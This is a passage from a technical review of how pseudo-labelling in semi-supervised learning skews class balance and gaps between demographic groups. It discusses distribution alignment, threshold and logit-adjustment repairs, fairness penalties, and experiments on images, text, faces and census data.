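The same work examined CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP can classify an image without labelled examples by checking which description, such as "a photo of a dog", fits it best. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes of nearly equal size, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, three times the true number. Keeping only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95 made the imbalance worse and left more than 60 classes with no pseudo-labels.

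The researchers attribute only part of the bias to similarity between classes. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and the ImageNet classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to closely resemble other classes. Images from such classes are easier to mislabel than images from distinctive classes. The evidence for this explanation is correlational.

When FixMatch used CLIP's confident pseudo-labels as its labelled set, the new model classified 55.7% of test images correctly, down from 59.6% for CLIP alone. Correcting for the skew raised accuracy to 68.3%. This is an extreme case because it involved no human labels, but it separates the effect of the labeller from any skew in the data.

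### Distribution alignment

The most direct repair is to make the pseudo-labels match the class shares that the pool is supposed to have. Distribution alignment multiplies each predicted probability by

assumed share of the class / average share the model now predicts for it,

and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model predicts 80% common and 20% rare on average, and the true shares are 60% and 40%. An image with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 becomes 0.36 and 0.64, so its pseudo-label changes from common to rare.

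If the assumed class shares are wrong, the same formula damages good predictions. Suppose a developer takes the shares from a labelled set that is 99% common, but the unlabelled pool is balanced and the model predicts 70% common and 30% rare. If the model correctly gives an image a probability of 0.95 for the rare class, the formula lowers it to 0.31, and the pseudo-label becomes "common".

Kim and colleagues tested this with ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch that includes distribution alignment. The labelled set had a class imbalance ratio of 100 in every case, and the figures are balanced accuracy.

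| Pool | Labels-only baseline | Shares copied from the labelled set | Shares estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same skew | 58.8% | 73.8% | not needed |
| Balanced | 58.8% | 48.3% | 85.0% |
| Reversed | 58.8% | 49.0% | 75.3% |

The method did about ten points worse than ignoring the unlabeled data when it used the wrong class shares, and 16 to 26 points better when it used estimated shares.

Their own method, DARP, tries to change the pseudo-labels as little as possible while matching the required class totals exactly. It penalizes changes to confident pseudo-labels more than changes to uncertain ones. DARP raised the two estimated results in the table to 89.7% and 80.1%. Matching the totals exactly helps only if they are right. If ambulances make up 5% of a pool but the developer believes they make up 20%, DARP has to put at least 15% of the pool's label weight in the wrong class.

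To estimate the shares, Kim and colleagues held back ten labelled images per class, trained a separate classifier on the rest, and measured how often it confused each class with each other class. They then worked backwards from the predictions on the pool, using the same algebra that recovers a true share from detection and false-alarm rates. At a ratio of 100, this left five images of the rarest class for training the separate classifier. A recall of 30% measured on ten images has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the estimate was rough, but it was accurate enough to make the method work. All the images came from CIFAR-10, so ships in the labelled set looked like ships in the pool and the classifier made similar mistakes on both, which may not be true in real projects.

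### Per-class thresholds

A second repair lowers the confidence threshold for classes that seldom clear it. *Erasing the Bias* (Gan and Wei, 2024) describes how FlexMatch does this, using each class's count of confident predictions to estimate how well the model has learned it. In a simple version, the threshold for a class is 0.95 times its count divided by the largest count. If the model confidently labels 1,000 images as cars and 600 as dogs, and cars have the largest count, the threshold for dogs drops to 0.57.

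FlexMatch treats a low count as a sign of difficulty, which is reasonable if the classes are equally common. In a pool of 950 cars and 50 ambulances, even a perfect model would count 19 times as many cars as ambulances. The threshold for ambulances would fall to 0.05, and every image the model classified as an ambulance would pass, however uncertain the prediction. Gan and Wei found that even on balanced data, FlexMatch corrected the skew only partly.

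Li and Zheng (2024), in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment*, replace such rules of thumb with thresholds and pseudo-label corrections learned from a class-balanced part of the labelled data. Their method outperformed earlier methods in their experiments, but tuning it uses up labelled examples of the rare classes.

### Logit adjustment

*Flexible Distribution Alignment* (2023) points out that a model trained on unequal classes still leans towards the common ones even when its pseudo-labels are correct. Logit adjustment corrects for this by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from its logit, the raw score that the network gives the class before converting scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to dividing the class's probability by that share and rescaling. Some versions build the adjustment into the training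 loss instead.

Suppose healthy eyes make up 90% of the training data, and the model gives an image a probability of 0.80 for "healthy" and 0.20 for "severe". Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling gives 0.31 and 0.69, so the prediction becomes "severe". This is the better prediction if the two classes are equally common in the target data. If the clinic's patients are also 90% healthy and the original probabilities were accurate, four out of five patients with images like this are healthy, so the adjustment makes the prediction worse.

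The balanced test sets in these experiments hide that drawback, because a shift towards the rare classes usually improves results on such sets. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) explicitly assumes throughout that the test set's classes are equally common. A developer whose target data are skewed should adjust to the class shares in those data instead of to equal shares.

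The developer can also get the class shares of the training set wrong. Suppose 400 human labels are 90% common and 10% rare, and 4,000 correctly pseudo-labelled images are balanced. The combined training set is then about 54% common. If the developer assumes 90%, the adjustment multiplies the odds of the rare class by 9, when the correct factor is about 1.2. An image's rare-class probability of 0.15 would rise to 0.61 instead of about 0.17.

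*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* avoids this problem by using the model's running average predictions in place of the true shares. With a labelled ratio of 200, this correction raised FixMatch's accuracy from 62.3% to 71.4% when the pool had the same skew, and from 72.1% to 83.5% when the pool was balanced. In another experiment, accuracy was 73.5% without the correction, 80.6% at the chosen strength and 77.7% at four times that strength.

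### Pools that follow no standard pattern

Several methods handle a pool with unknown class shares by comparing it with a few standard patterns. One of them, ACR, estimates the shares and adjusts the logits according to how far those shares are from a skewed, a balanced and a reversed pattern. It does well when the pool matches one of the three. In *ULFine* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), ACR reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a balanced pool and 85.0% with a reversed one, compared with 73.0% and 62.5% for FixMatch.

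*Keep It on a Leash* tested pools whose class sizes followed an arbitrary order, and ran ACR without the three patterns. At a ratio of 150, when the pool matched the labelled set, ACR scored 68.3% and FixMatch, which has no repair for skewed classes, scored 64.5%. With an arbitrary pool, ACR fell to 48.2% and FixMatch to 57.7%. ACR's results had a standard deviation of eight points between runs, and the full method might have done better.

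The method proposed in the same paper avoids estimating the pool's class shares. It trains on the labelled set for 30 epochs (passes through the data), then accepts a pseudo-label only if the lightly altered and heavily altered copies of an image get the same class and both clear the threshold. It counts the human labels and accepted pseudo-labels in each class, and uses those counts for logit adjustment. The counts describe the data that the classifier actually trains on, so the rest of the pool does not matter, but they are accurate only if the accepted pseudo-labels are. The method reached 76.4% with the arbitrary pool, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with logit adjustment and true labels for every image.

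The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and far fewer images of each. With at most 50 labels per class, a ratio of 10 and an arbitrary pool, the new method scored 51.5% and FixMatch 48.9%. Three methods designed for skewed classes scored between 34.0% and 44.3%, and also trailed FixMatch when the pool matched the labelled set. But in the comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, ACR beat FixMatch on CIFAR-100 by 55.2% to 50.7%. That experiment used up to 150 labels per class and kept ACR's three patterns, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend on how the benchmark is designed.

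### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the experiments so far used small networks trained from scratch. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, which has its own skews. Gan and Wei found that a pretrained vision model produces more pseudo-labels for some classes than for others, and that semi-supervised training amplifies the difference. The model's confidence was also unreliable. On CIFAR-100, it was higher after training with 25 labels per class than with 100.

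The effect is largest when labels are very scarce. *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch. With one label per class, one class received about 35% of the pseudo-labels, although its true share was 10%. The table gives error rates for FixMatch, FlexMatch, the running-average correction and the method from *Erasing the Bias*, which gives classes the model learns more slowly a larger margin during training.

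| Labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | Running average | *Erasing the Bias* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7% | 38.3% | 21.7% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

With four labels per class, the repairs made no difference. With one label per class, the running average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the average is unreliable early in training because the model's predictions are unstable, and they add a score that is meant to weaken the correction then. In their test, adding this score alone reduced the error rate from 22.0% to 5.1%. But by the published formula, the score adds the same amount to every class's logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gain must therefore come from chance or from code that differs from the formula, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.

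Zhang, Li and colleagues studied rare classes directly, using CLIP on skewed versions of CIFAR. Training only a new classifier on top of the frozen model mostly improved the common classes. Light fine-tuning, which updates a small part of the model, produced fewer wrong pseudo-labels but made the model more confident in the wrong ones, so a confidence threshold was less effective at filtering them out. Fine-tuning the whole model did worse than training from scratch. *LIFT+* (2025) found a similar pattern with fully labeled data, where most of the gain from training a classifier on frozen CLIP went to the common classes.

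Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that light fine-tuning brings negligible benefits to rare classes, but their results suggest this is too strong for CIFAR-10. With a labelled ratio of 100 and a matching pool, light fine-tuning scored 93.2% on the balanced test set. Only three of the ten classes had 20 or fewer labels, so those three must have averaged at least 77% recall, even if the other seven were perfect. FixMatch trained from scratch averaged 67.8% over all ten classes, and presumably less on the rare ones. Their corrected method, which combines CLIP's text-based predictions with those of the trained classifier, reached 96.5%.

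CIFAR-10 has also become a weak test of these models. Zhang, Mai and colleagues, who built the benchmark with the retinal task, report that a simple classifier on a frozen pretrained model already reaches 85.0% to 91.7% on CIFAR-10. A class with only five labelled ships is not really rare for a model that saw a great many ships in pretraining, but a rare disease may well be rare for it.

Newer work still relies on confidence. In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found far more errors among low-confidence pseudo-labels than among high-confidence ones, and trained a separate small module on each of three confidence levels. They broke down errors by confidence but not by class, so their analysis doesn't show whether the confident mistakes fall mainly on rare classes.

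### Language models as labellers

Pseudo-labels written by large language models can also be skewed on balanced data. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) used language models to label five balanced text datasets. The pseudo-labels were nearly balanced for film reviews and news topics. For Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, the most common class appeared about twice as often as the least common. This is consistent with the explanation that similar classes cause skew, since four-star and five-star reviews are easier to confuse than positive and negative film reviews. The method gave less weight to pseudo-labels that seemed wrong, and its accuracy held up despite the skew.

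Such labels can be both useful and biased. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) used GPT models to label 48,389 texts about homelessness for the attitudes they express. A small model trained on these labels scored 35.2 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall and gives every category equal weight. The same model scored 25.5 when trained on the few human labels alone. The model trained on GPT labels still misjudged how common some attitudes were, and the researchers warn that a model trained this way inherits its teacher's bias.

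Averaging a language model's labels over several prompts may not remove their bias, because averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that the biases in these labels keep the same direction across datasets and prompts. The survey also describes a dataset showing that many toxicity classifiers associate the mere mention of a demographic group with toxic speech.

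In *Who Gets Counted?* (November 2026), language models inferred people's race from their names, and the researchers added the answers to a standard statistical method based on surname and neighbourhood. Compared with a recalibrated version of the standard method, this improved accuracy and reduced the error in an estimated gap between White and Black people in party registration, but it increased the error in the estimated age gap with two of the three models. The original version of the standard method, without any language model, had smaller errors on both gaps. Labels that were better on average therefore did not guarantee better estimates of the differences between groups. The study did not train a second model on these labels, so it measures the first step of amplification but not the feedback.

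### What skewed classes leave out

Most of these experiments use artificial skews that favour the repairs. Deleting ships at random makes ships rarer but leaves the remaining ones typical. In practice, the examples of a rare class often look different because they come from other clinics or cameras, and then the confusion rates measured on the labelled set no longer apply to the pool. The smooth decline in class sizes is also artificial. A few tests use natural skews instead. On ImageNet-127, whose training and test sets both have naturally unequal classes, Zhang, Li and colleagues report 42.3% for FixMatch and 63.9% for the best combination of repairs trained from scratch, so the repairs also help when the skew doesn't come from deleting images.

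A more basic limit is that classes are not social groups. A developer can count the pseudo-labels for each class because the model predicts classes, but a social group usually cuts across classes and doesn't appear in the output. Like class-mass normalisation, distribution alignment corrects totals for the whole pool, not for each group. If two hospitals each have 100 severe cases, and a model labels 150 eyes from the first and 50 from the second as severe, the total is correct, so distribution alignment changes nothing.

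## Controlled experiments on demographic groups

Researchers can measure how training on unlabelled data affects a model's results for men and women, or for people of different races, only with data that record each person's group. In some experiments on such data, training on pseudo-labels widened the gaps between groups, and in others it narrowed them. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers designed the experiments and what they measured.

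### Toxic comments about race and gender

Zhu and colleagues tested three semi-supervised methods: MixMatch, UDA (another form of consistency training) and MixText, which blends pairs of texts. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, news articles, questions from Yahoo Answers and online comments. In the main comparisons they balanced both the labelled set and the unlabelled pool, so differences in group size could not cause a disparity.

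The CIFAR-100 experiment simulates hidden groups. The model learned to sort images into 20 broad categories of five kinds of object each, and the researchers measured its accuracy on each of the 100 kinds. The model never received the finer labels, much as a clinic's model may not know which region a patient comes from. Accuracy fell for some kinds after the unlabeled pool was added. Kinds with higher baseline accuracy, from training on labeled data alone, tended to gain more, which is consistent with Theorem 2. Random error in the baseline is unlikely to explain this trend, because a baseline accuracy that was too high by chance would make the benefit ratio too low.

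The comments come from Jigsaw Toxicity, a public dataset that records whether each comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. The groups are therefore based on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. For race, Zhu and colleagues used 11,350 comments that mention Asian, Black, Latin or white people, half of them toxic. The eight combinations of race and label ranged from 282 toxic comments about Latin people to 3,254 toxic comments about white people. A random labelled set of 400 would contain about ten toxic comments about Latin people and 115 about white people.

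The table gives the benefit ratio for each combination, in per cent. The first three columns use 400 labels.

| Comments | Unbalanced | Labelled set balanced | Both sets balanced | Both balanced, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Toxic, Black | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Toxic, Latin | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Toxic, white | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
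| Non-toxic, Asian | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Non-toxic, Black | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Non-toxic, Latin | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| Non-toxic, white | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.28 | 17.29 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

The researchers balanced the labelled set by sampling the eight combinations equally often during training. Balancing the pool this way would be impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the group and true label of every comment. The number of negative ratios fell from three to two to one as the data became more balanced, and there were none with more labels.

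In the unbalanced column, accuracy rose on toxic comments about Black and Latin people and fell on non-toxic ones, while the reverse happened for white people. Training on the pool therefore made the model label more comments about Black and Latin people as toxic and fewer about white people, a pattern the standard deviation doesn't capture. This reading assumes that full labelling would have raised accuracy for every combination, as one would expect. The proportions of toxic comments in the data don't explain the pattern, since 55% of the comments about white people were toxic, compared with 47% for Black people and 36% for Latin people. The association may have come from a pretrained language model, but the experiment doesn't show its source.

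Zhu and colleagues held out a tenth of the data for testing, so these ratios are based on only about 140 comments per combination after balancing. Two extra errors would produce the ratio of −7.4% if full labelling could have corrected 27. Two errors in 140 could easily be chance, so the exact number of negative ratios means little. The shrinking spread is better evidence because it also appeared on CIFAR-100 and for gender.

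It is unclear how many labels were used for the last column. The main results list 800, twice the original number, but the appendix lists the same spread of 7.64 points for 1,200 labels and a spread of 11.69 for 800. The improvement may therefore have required three times the original number of labels. Even then, the average benefit ratio was only 15.1%, which means the pool supplied about 15% of the gain full labelling would have brought.

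For gender, the spread of benefit ratios fell from 88.5 points to 34.2 with balancing and to 13.1 with more labels. The 88.5-point figure may be unreliable because the unbalanced data had only 779 comments about transgender people, which would leave about 80 for testing, and the ratio is unstable when the possible gain is small. The spread in plain accuracy is steadier, and balancing reduced it from 12.9 points to 8.7.

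### Recognising gender in faces

Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, started from a much more lopsided model, a publicly available classifier trained on a public dataset of labelled faces to tell men from women. On a test set of 2,504 faces, half of them women and most of them East Asian, it correctly classified 97.94% of the men and 48.61% of the women.

The pool consisted of 86,744 photographs, without their gender labels, from FairFace, a collection spread evenly over seven racial groups. In each round, the model labelled the pool and was then trained on its confident predictions. In some runs, the researchers also balanced the training data by keeping equal numbers of images labelled "man" and "woman" and discarding the surplus. This needs no record of anyone's group, unlike in most tasks, because the model predicts the group itself.

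The table gives accuracy by gender for FixMatch with a threshold of 0.9.

| Unlabelled pool | Forced balance | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| Varied faces | no | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| Varied faces | yes | 82.4% | 77.3% |
| Black faces only | no | 99.1% | 43.7% |
| Black faces only | yes | 96.7% | 52.1% |
| East Asian women only | no | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| East Asian women only | yes | 90.3% | 44.1% |

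Dong and colleagues argue that standard methods such as FixMatch often reinforce existing biases. On the varied pool, however, FixMatch without forced balancing narrowed the gap between men and women from 49 points to 43. In a separate test, a single round of plain pseudo-labelling at the same threshold raised accuracy on women to 65.4% and cut the gap to 28 points. Repeating the procedure may therefore have undone much of the first round's gain, which would fit with confirmation bias.

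In the single-round test, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 gave accuracies on women of 57.1% and 60.5%. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so both thresholds accept every image and the two runs should have been identical. A difference of three points can therefore arise by chance.

The result from the pool of Black faces is suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy on women fell from 48.61% to 43.66%, while accuracy on men rose by one point. This is bias amplification relative to the starting model, and theory predicts this direction when the model mislabels many women. But it is a single run, and the drop is not much larger than the noise. The test faces were mostly East Asian, so the experiment also doesn't show what happened to accuracy on Black women.

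Forced balancing had much larger effects, and a simple example shows why it can help. Suppose a pool has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model labels all of the men and half of the women as "man". It produces 1,500 "man" labels, 500 of them wrong, and 500 "woman" labels, all correct. Keeping 500 of each leaves about 167 wrong labels in 1,000. The share of wrong labels falls from 25% to 17%, and the model no longer trains on three times as many "men" as "women".

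In a pool of women only, every "man" label is wrong. Forced balancing then guarantees that half of the training labels are wrong. If the model would have labelled 70% of the images correctly, balancing raises the error from 30% to 50%. If it would have got only 36% right, balancing lowers the error from 64% to 50%. Dong and colleagues don't report these counts, but this would account for an otherwise puzzling pair of results. With FixMatch, balancing this pool cut accuracy on women from 74.6% to 44.1%. With FlexMatch, it raised accuracy on women from 36.0% to 60.3%. (For the balanced FixMatch run, the published overall accuracy of 71.6% doesn't match the two group figures, which average 67.2%. Either number is far below the 81.3% without balancing.)

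FlexMatch could also reverse the gap. Without forced balancing, it scored 67.8% on men and 90.6% on women with the varied pool, and 19.0% on men and 89.3% on women with a pool that was 80% men. With this starting model, FlexMatch probably gave the class "woman" the lower threshold, so it may have admitted many men under that label. Balancing made both results less extreme. But on a varied pool with equal numbers of men and women, FlexMatch with forced balancing scored only 40.1% on women, worse than the starting model, so a varied pool did not always make balancing safe.

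Dong and colleagues also trained the starting model on FairFace with its true labels, which gave 95.4% accuracy on men and 79.7% on women. Forced balancing on the varied pool gave women 92% of the gain that true labels gave them. This ratio is misleading for men because true labels slightly lowered their accuracy. Dividing their 15.6-point loss from balancing by that small loss would give a large positive number, which would look like a benefit.

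### Feedback over many rounds

The face experiments ran for a few rounds. Taori and Hashimoto ran the same kind of loop for much longer, with new human labels arriving in every round. Their feedback bound is an upper limit on how far a skew can grow. They tested it on one task where the model's predictions closely matched the mix of labels in its data and on one where they did not.

The first experiment used synthetic CIFAR-style images, half of them dogs and the rest split among the other nine classes. The model started with 50,000 labelled images and received 5,000 more per round, reaching 500,000 after 90 rounds. When the model itself labelled 80% of the new images, the share of its predictions that were "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy improved in both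 cases because the training set was growing.

The other experiment used imSitu, a collection of photographs in which a model has to name the activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities for which 60% to 80% of the labelled people were women, with an average of 70%. A model trained only on human labels already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new images and 95% when it labelled half.

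Most of this amplification came from ordinary training on human labels, which added 20 points before any feedback. Sixteen rounds of pseudo-labels then added five to seven. Feedback also made predictions more male for activities that mostly showed men. A developer who tracked only the overall share of women might have missed both the male and female shifts, because they push that share in opposite directions.

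The difference between dogs and people fits the example of nurses and doctors. A dog is usually easy to recognise, and the classifier reaches 94% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10, so it seldom has to rely on how common dogs are. In many activity photographs the person may be small, turned away or partly hidden, and a model that has to guess will tend to choose the more common gender for that activity. A low rate of amplification on an easy class is therefore weak evidence about groups that are hard for a model to tell apart.

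### Experiments in which unlabelled data narrowed the gaps

Other researchers expected unlabelled data to make models fairer, because such data contain no biased human labels. Pseudo-labels can bring the bias back, but in several experiments the gaps between groups shrank anyway.

Noroozi, Mojab and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks*, used the Adult dataset, which contains census records for 45,222 people and asks whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Men do so more often than women. The researchers kept the labels of 100 to 300 people, treated the rest of the training records as the pool, and kept pseudo-labels above a threshold of 0.99. They trained a small neural network to minimise

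α × classification loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss,

where the fairness loss could be, for example, the gap between men's and women's average predicted probability of a high income. (The full formula also includes a term that discourages large weights.) With 100 labels, both accuracy and the gap in high-income predictions improved as they added unlabelled records. At the same level of fairness, the method was also more accurate than an earlier network with the same fairness loss but no pool, and its advantage was larger when labels were scarcer.

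The fairness loss also uses the unlabelled pool. Comparing men's and women's average predictions doesn't require anyone's true income, so unlabelled people count as much as labelled ones. If a third of 100 labelled people are women and the model predicts a high income for a quarter of everyone, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. With more than 31,000 unlabelled people, the standard deviation is about half a point. Noroozi and colleagues didn't report a version with the pool but without the fairness loss, so their results don't separate the effect of pseudo-labels from the effect of measuring the gap more precisely.

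*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the combination of label propagation and a constrained classifier described earlier. According to the paper, the unlabeled pool reduces the gap between groups when the benefit of a larger training set outweighs the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. A larger training set narrows the gap by making predictions depend less on which examples happened to be in it, while wrong pseudo-labels widen the gap if they fall more heavily on one group.

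This is close to the trade-off in Theorem 2 between wrong labels and lower sampling error, so the optimists and pessimists agree on the mechanism but differ in what they count as harm. Under the 2020 condition, a pool that mislabels 30% of both groups does not widen the gap, although it makes predictions worse for everyone. The proof also assumes that adding the pool leaves the model's systematic error unchanged, which is doubtful if the pseudo-labels repeat the first model's mistakes.

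The same work contains a warning about where to apply a fairness constraint. The researchers tried to equalise the error rates of two groups, which requires knowing the right answers. They applied the constraint to the labelled set alone, to the pool alone, to both separately, or to the two merged. The table shows the gap in error rates, in points, at the strictest setting.

| Constraint applied to | Bank customers, by age | Titanic passengers, by gender |
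|---|---|---|
| Labelled set only | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| Pool only | 18.5 | 40.0 |
| Each separately | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Both merged | 9.9 | 1.8 |

When the constraint covered only the unlabeled pool, the gap doubled for bank customers and grew fourteenfold for Titanic passengers. A model can satisfy such a constraint by equalizing its errors as measured against its own pseudo-labels, which are wrong more often for some groups than others. Zhang and colleagues also note that those labels keep changing during training. The Titanic test sets had about 200 passengers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap of 40 points is too large to be explained by the small test sets.

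*Fairness in Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, describes a related method that resamples the pseudo-labelled data and combines several models. This should cancel some of the noise from wrong labels, but it can't cancel mistakes that all of the models share.

*Fair-SSL* (2021) obtained a good result after extensive data preparation. It compared four ways of producing pseudo-labels, including self-training and label propagation, on ten datasets that included census, credit and medical records. The method starts with labels for 10% of the data and screens them in two steps. It first trains one model on men and another on women, and keeps a person's label only if both models predict it correctly. It then selects equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. After pseudo-labelling, it generates artificial examples until the four combinations are the same size.

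They report that the method performed about as well as three established techniques for reducing bias, one of which used all the labels. On the Adult data, four measures of the gap between men and women ranged from 0.12 to 0.56 for an ordinary model and from 0.03 to 0.05 for the version with label propagation. But accuracy fell from 83% to 66%, and the share of low earners wrongly classified as high earners rose from 7% to 38%. About three quarters of the people in these data are low earners, so classifying everyone as a low earner would have been more accurate. The screening step also needs a label for every person in the training data, so the method doesn't save 90% of the labelling. The results show that a model can reach small gaps with few labels if someone has already selected them carefully.

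Pseudo-labels can also mark a person's demographic group instead of the outcome. In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a pretrained model predicted each speaker's gender, and the training procedure used the predictions to reweight the examples, whose emotion labels came with the dataset. The gap in true-positive rates between genders shrank by 28.8% relative to ordinary training, and accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. Without a pretrained detector for race or age, the researchers grouped speakers by clustering their recordings. Reweighting with 16 clusters reduced the gap between races from 0.183 to 0.147, but with 32 clusters the gap fell only to 0.172. Mistakes in these pseudo-labels make the reweighting less precise, but they don't add errors to the emotion labels the model learns from.

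### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy each group gained from the pool. Noroozi and colleagues measured gaps between groups in a model's decisions or error rates, as did most of the *Fair-SSL* comparisons. A pool can shrink those gaps while reducing accuracy, as the Adult results for *Fair-SSL* show. Nothing in the experiments on toxic comments rules out that the gap in toxic labels shrank in some settings while accuracy fell for one group.

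The methods also differ. All of the studies that used unlabelled data to narrow outcome gaps added a fairness constraint, a fairness penalty or rebalancing. Zhu and colleagues tested methods that had none of these, and when they added balancing by hand, the spread between groups also shrank. Dong and colleagues saw a similar difference between plain and balanced pseudo-labels on varied faces. It seems that unlabelled data do not reliably narrow gaps on their own but can help a method that already aims at equal treatment.

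The quality of the first model also matters. Zhang and colleagues had 4,000 labels for their health and bank data and used simple classifiers that need few examples, so most pseudo-labels were probably right. Zhu and colleagues had 400 labels for eight combinations of race and toxicity, and average accuracy after semi-supervised training was about 67%. The face classifier was initially less than 50% accurate on women. By Theorem 2, an unlabeled pool is most likely to do harm in the last two cases.

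The pool's make-up explains much of the variation within the face study but not the difference between the other studies. Noroozi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues drew the labelled set, the pool and the test set from the same data, as did Zhu and colleagues in their main comparisons. None of these experiments therefore tested a pool that differs from the people the model will be used on.

Knowing the group can help even when the pseudo-labels are badly wrong for it. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* tests a corrected loss that subtracts the pseudo-label error measured on human-labelled examples. In one version of its simulation, the model had access to the group, and the pseudo-labels of one group were shifted by amounts from 0.1 to 7. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected method matched or beat every alternative at every size of shift, and its lead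 grew with the shift. The method used human labels to correct the group's error, which the bank and Titanic constraints tried to do with pseudo-labels. But this was artificial data with a known, constant error, which is the easiest kind to correct.

### Fairness penalties that block pseudo-labels

A fairness penalty and a confidence threshold can work against each other, an effect that Liang and Li (2026) call masking collapse in *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL*. The penalty pushes the groups' average predictions together, and a weak model can often do this most easily by moving everyone's probability towards the same middling value. The predictions then fall below the threshold, so the model gets no pseudo-labels and the unlabelled pool drops out of training.

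Suppose a lender's model gives most applicants in group A a 97% probability of repaying and most in group B a 3% probability. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the first group's predictions produce pseudo-labels of "repay" and the second's produce pseudo-labels of "default". A strong penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions could push the model to give everyone 60%. The gap is then zero, but no prediction of repayment or default reaches the threshold. Liang and Li proved that the pseudo-label loss is zero for all models near such a model, so small changes to its weights don't produce new pseudo-labels. Only the few labelled examples can move the model out of this state, and the penalty counteracts their effect.

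A model can give groups equal averages without being uncertain. If it gave 30% of each group a probability of 0.98 and the rest 0.02, the gap would also be zero and every prediction would clear the threshold. To make such predictions, the model has to learn who in each group will repay, which is hard with few labels. The proof shows that the trap exists, but experiments are needed to show whether training ends up in it.

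In one experiment, Liang and Li used the Adult data to train FixMatch with a fairness penalty. The model had to predict 23 variables at once, including income, type of employer and occupation. With the penalty weight fixed at 100, only 2% of the pseudo-labels cleared the confidence threshold, and the average F1 score was 0.15 out of 1. FixMatch without a penalty scored only 0.184, so the unlabelled pool was contributing little even without the penalty. Liang and Li describe the set-up as a stress test, and predicting 23 variables with a penalty on each is harsher than most real uses.

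The results for income alone are easier to interpret, although they don't show how much of the damage came from lost pseudo-labels.

| Training on the Adult data | Gap in high-income predictions between men and women | F1 score for income |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, no penalty | 34 points | 0.675 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 7 points | 0.485 |
| Liang and Li's adaptive penalty | 21 points | 0.693 |

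The adaptive method raises or lowers the penalty after each pass through the data, based on the model's score on labelled validation data, the gap, and signs of trouble in the pseudo-labels, such as a drop in the share that clears the threshold. It also adds a second penalty that rewards confident predictions. On income it kept the F1 score but left a gap three times as large as the fixed penalty did, so it avoids the collapse partly by enforcing fairness less strictly. It also needs labelled validation examples, which are assumed to be scarce in semi-supervised learning.

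On COMPAS, the records used to predict reoffending, a fixed penalty cut a measure of the gap between men and women from 0.069 to 0.004, while the F1 score dropped only from 0.330 to 0.319. Strong penalties can therefore cause masking collapse, but combining the two techniques doesn't always do so. Noroozi and colleagues combined a fairness loss with an even stricter threshold of 0.99 and found that accuracy rose with the size of the pool, although they didn't report how many pseudo-labels passed the threshold.

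The share of pseudo-labels that clear the threshold doesn't reveal every failure. Liang and Li found a second failure in which the model gives everyone nearly the same answer. This also makes the gap close to zero, and if the answer is confident, almost every pseudo-label clears the threshold. On census data with nine racial groups, one simple automatic controller ended in this state in five of six settings, with all five pseudo-labelling methods they tried. A developer can detect it by checking how much the predictions vary from person to person. All these experiments used tables of personal records, and Liang and Li leave open whether the same failures occur with images or text.

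## Benchmarks where the data differ

Most of the experiments described so far drew the labelled set, the unlabelled pool and the test set from the same data. In practice, the three often come from different places. A hospital may want a model trained on other hospitals' labels, or a company may fill its pool with whatever images are cheapest to collect. Several benchmarks reproduce such differences. In some of them, adding unlabelled data lowered accuracy on the target data even though both came from the same place.

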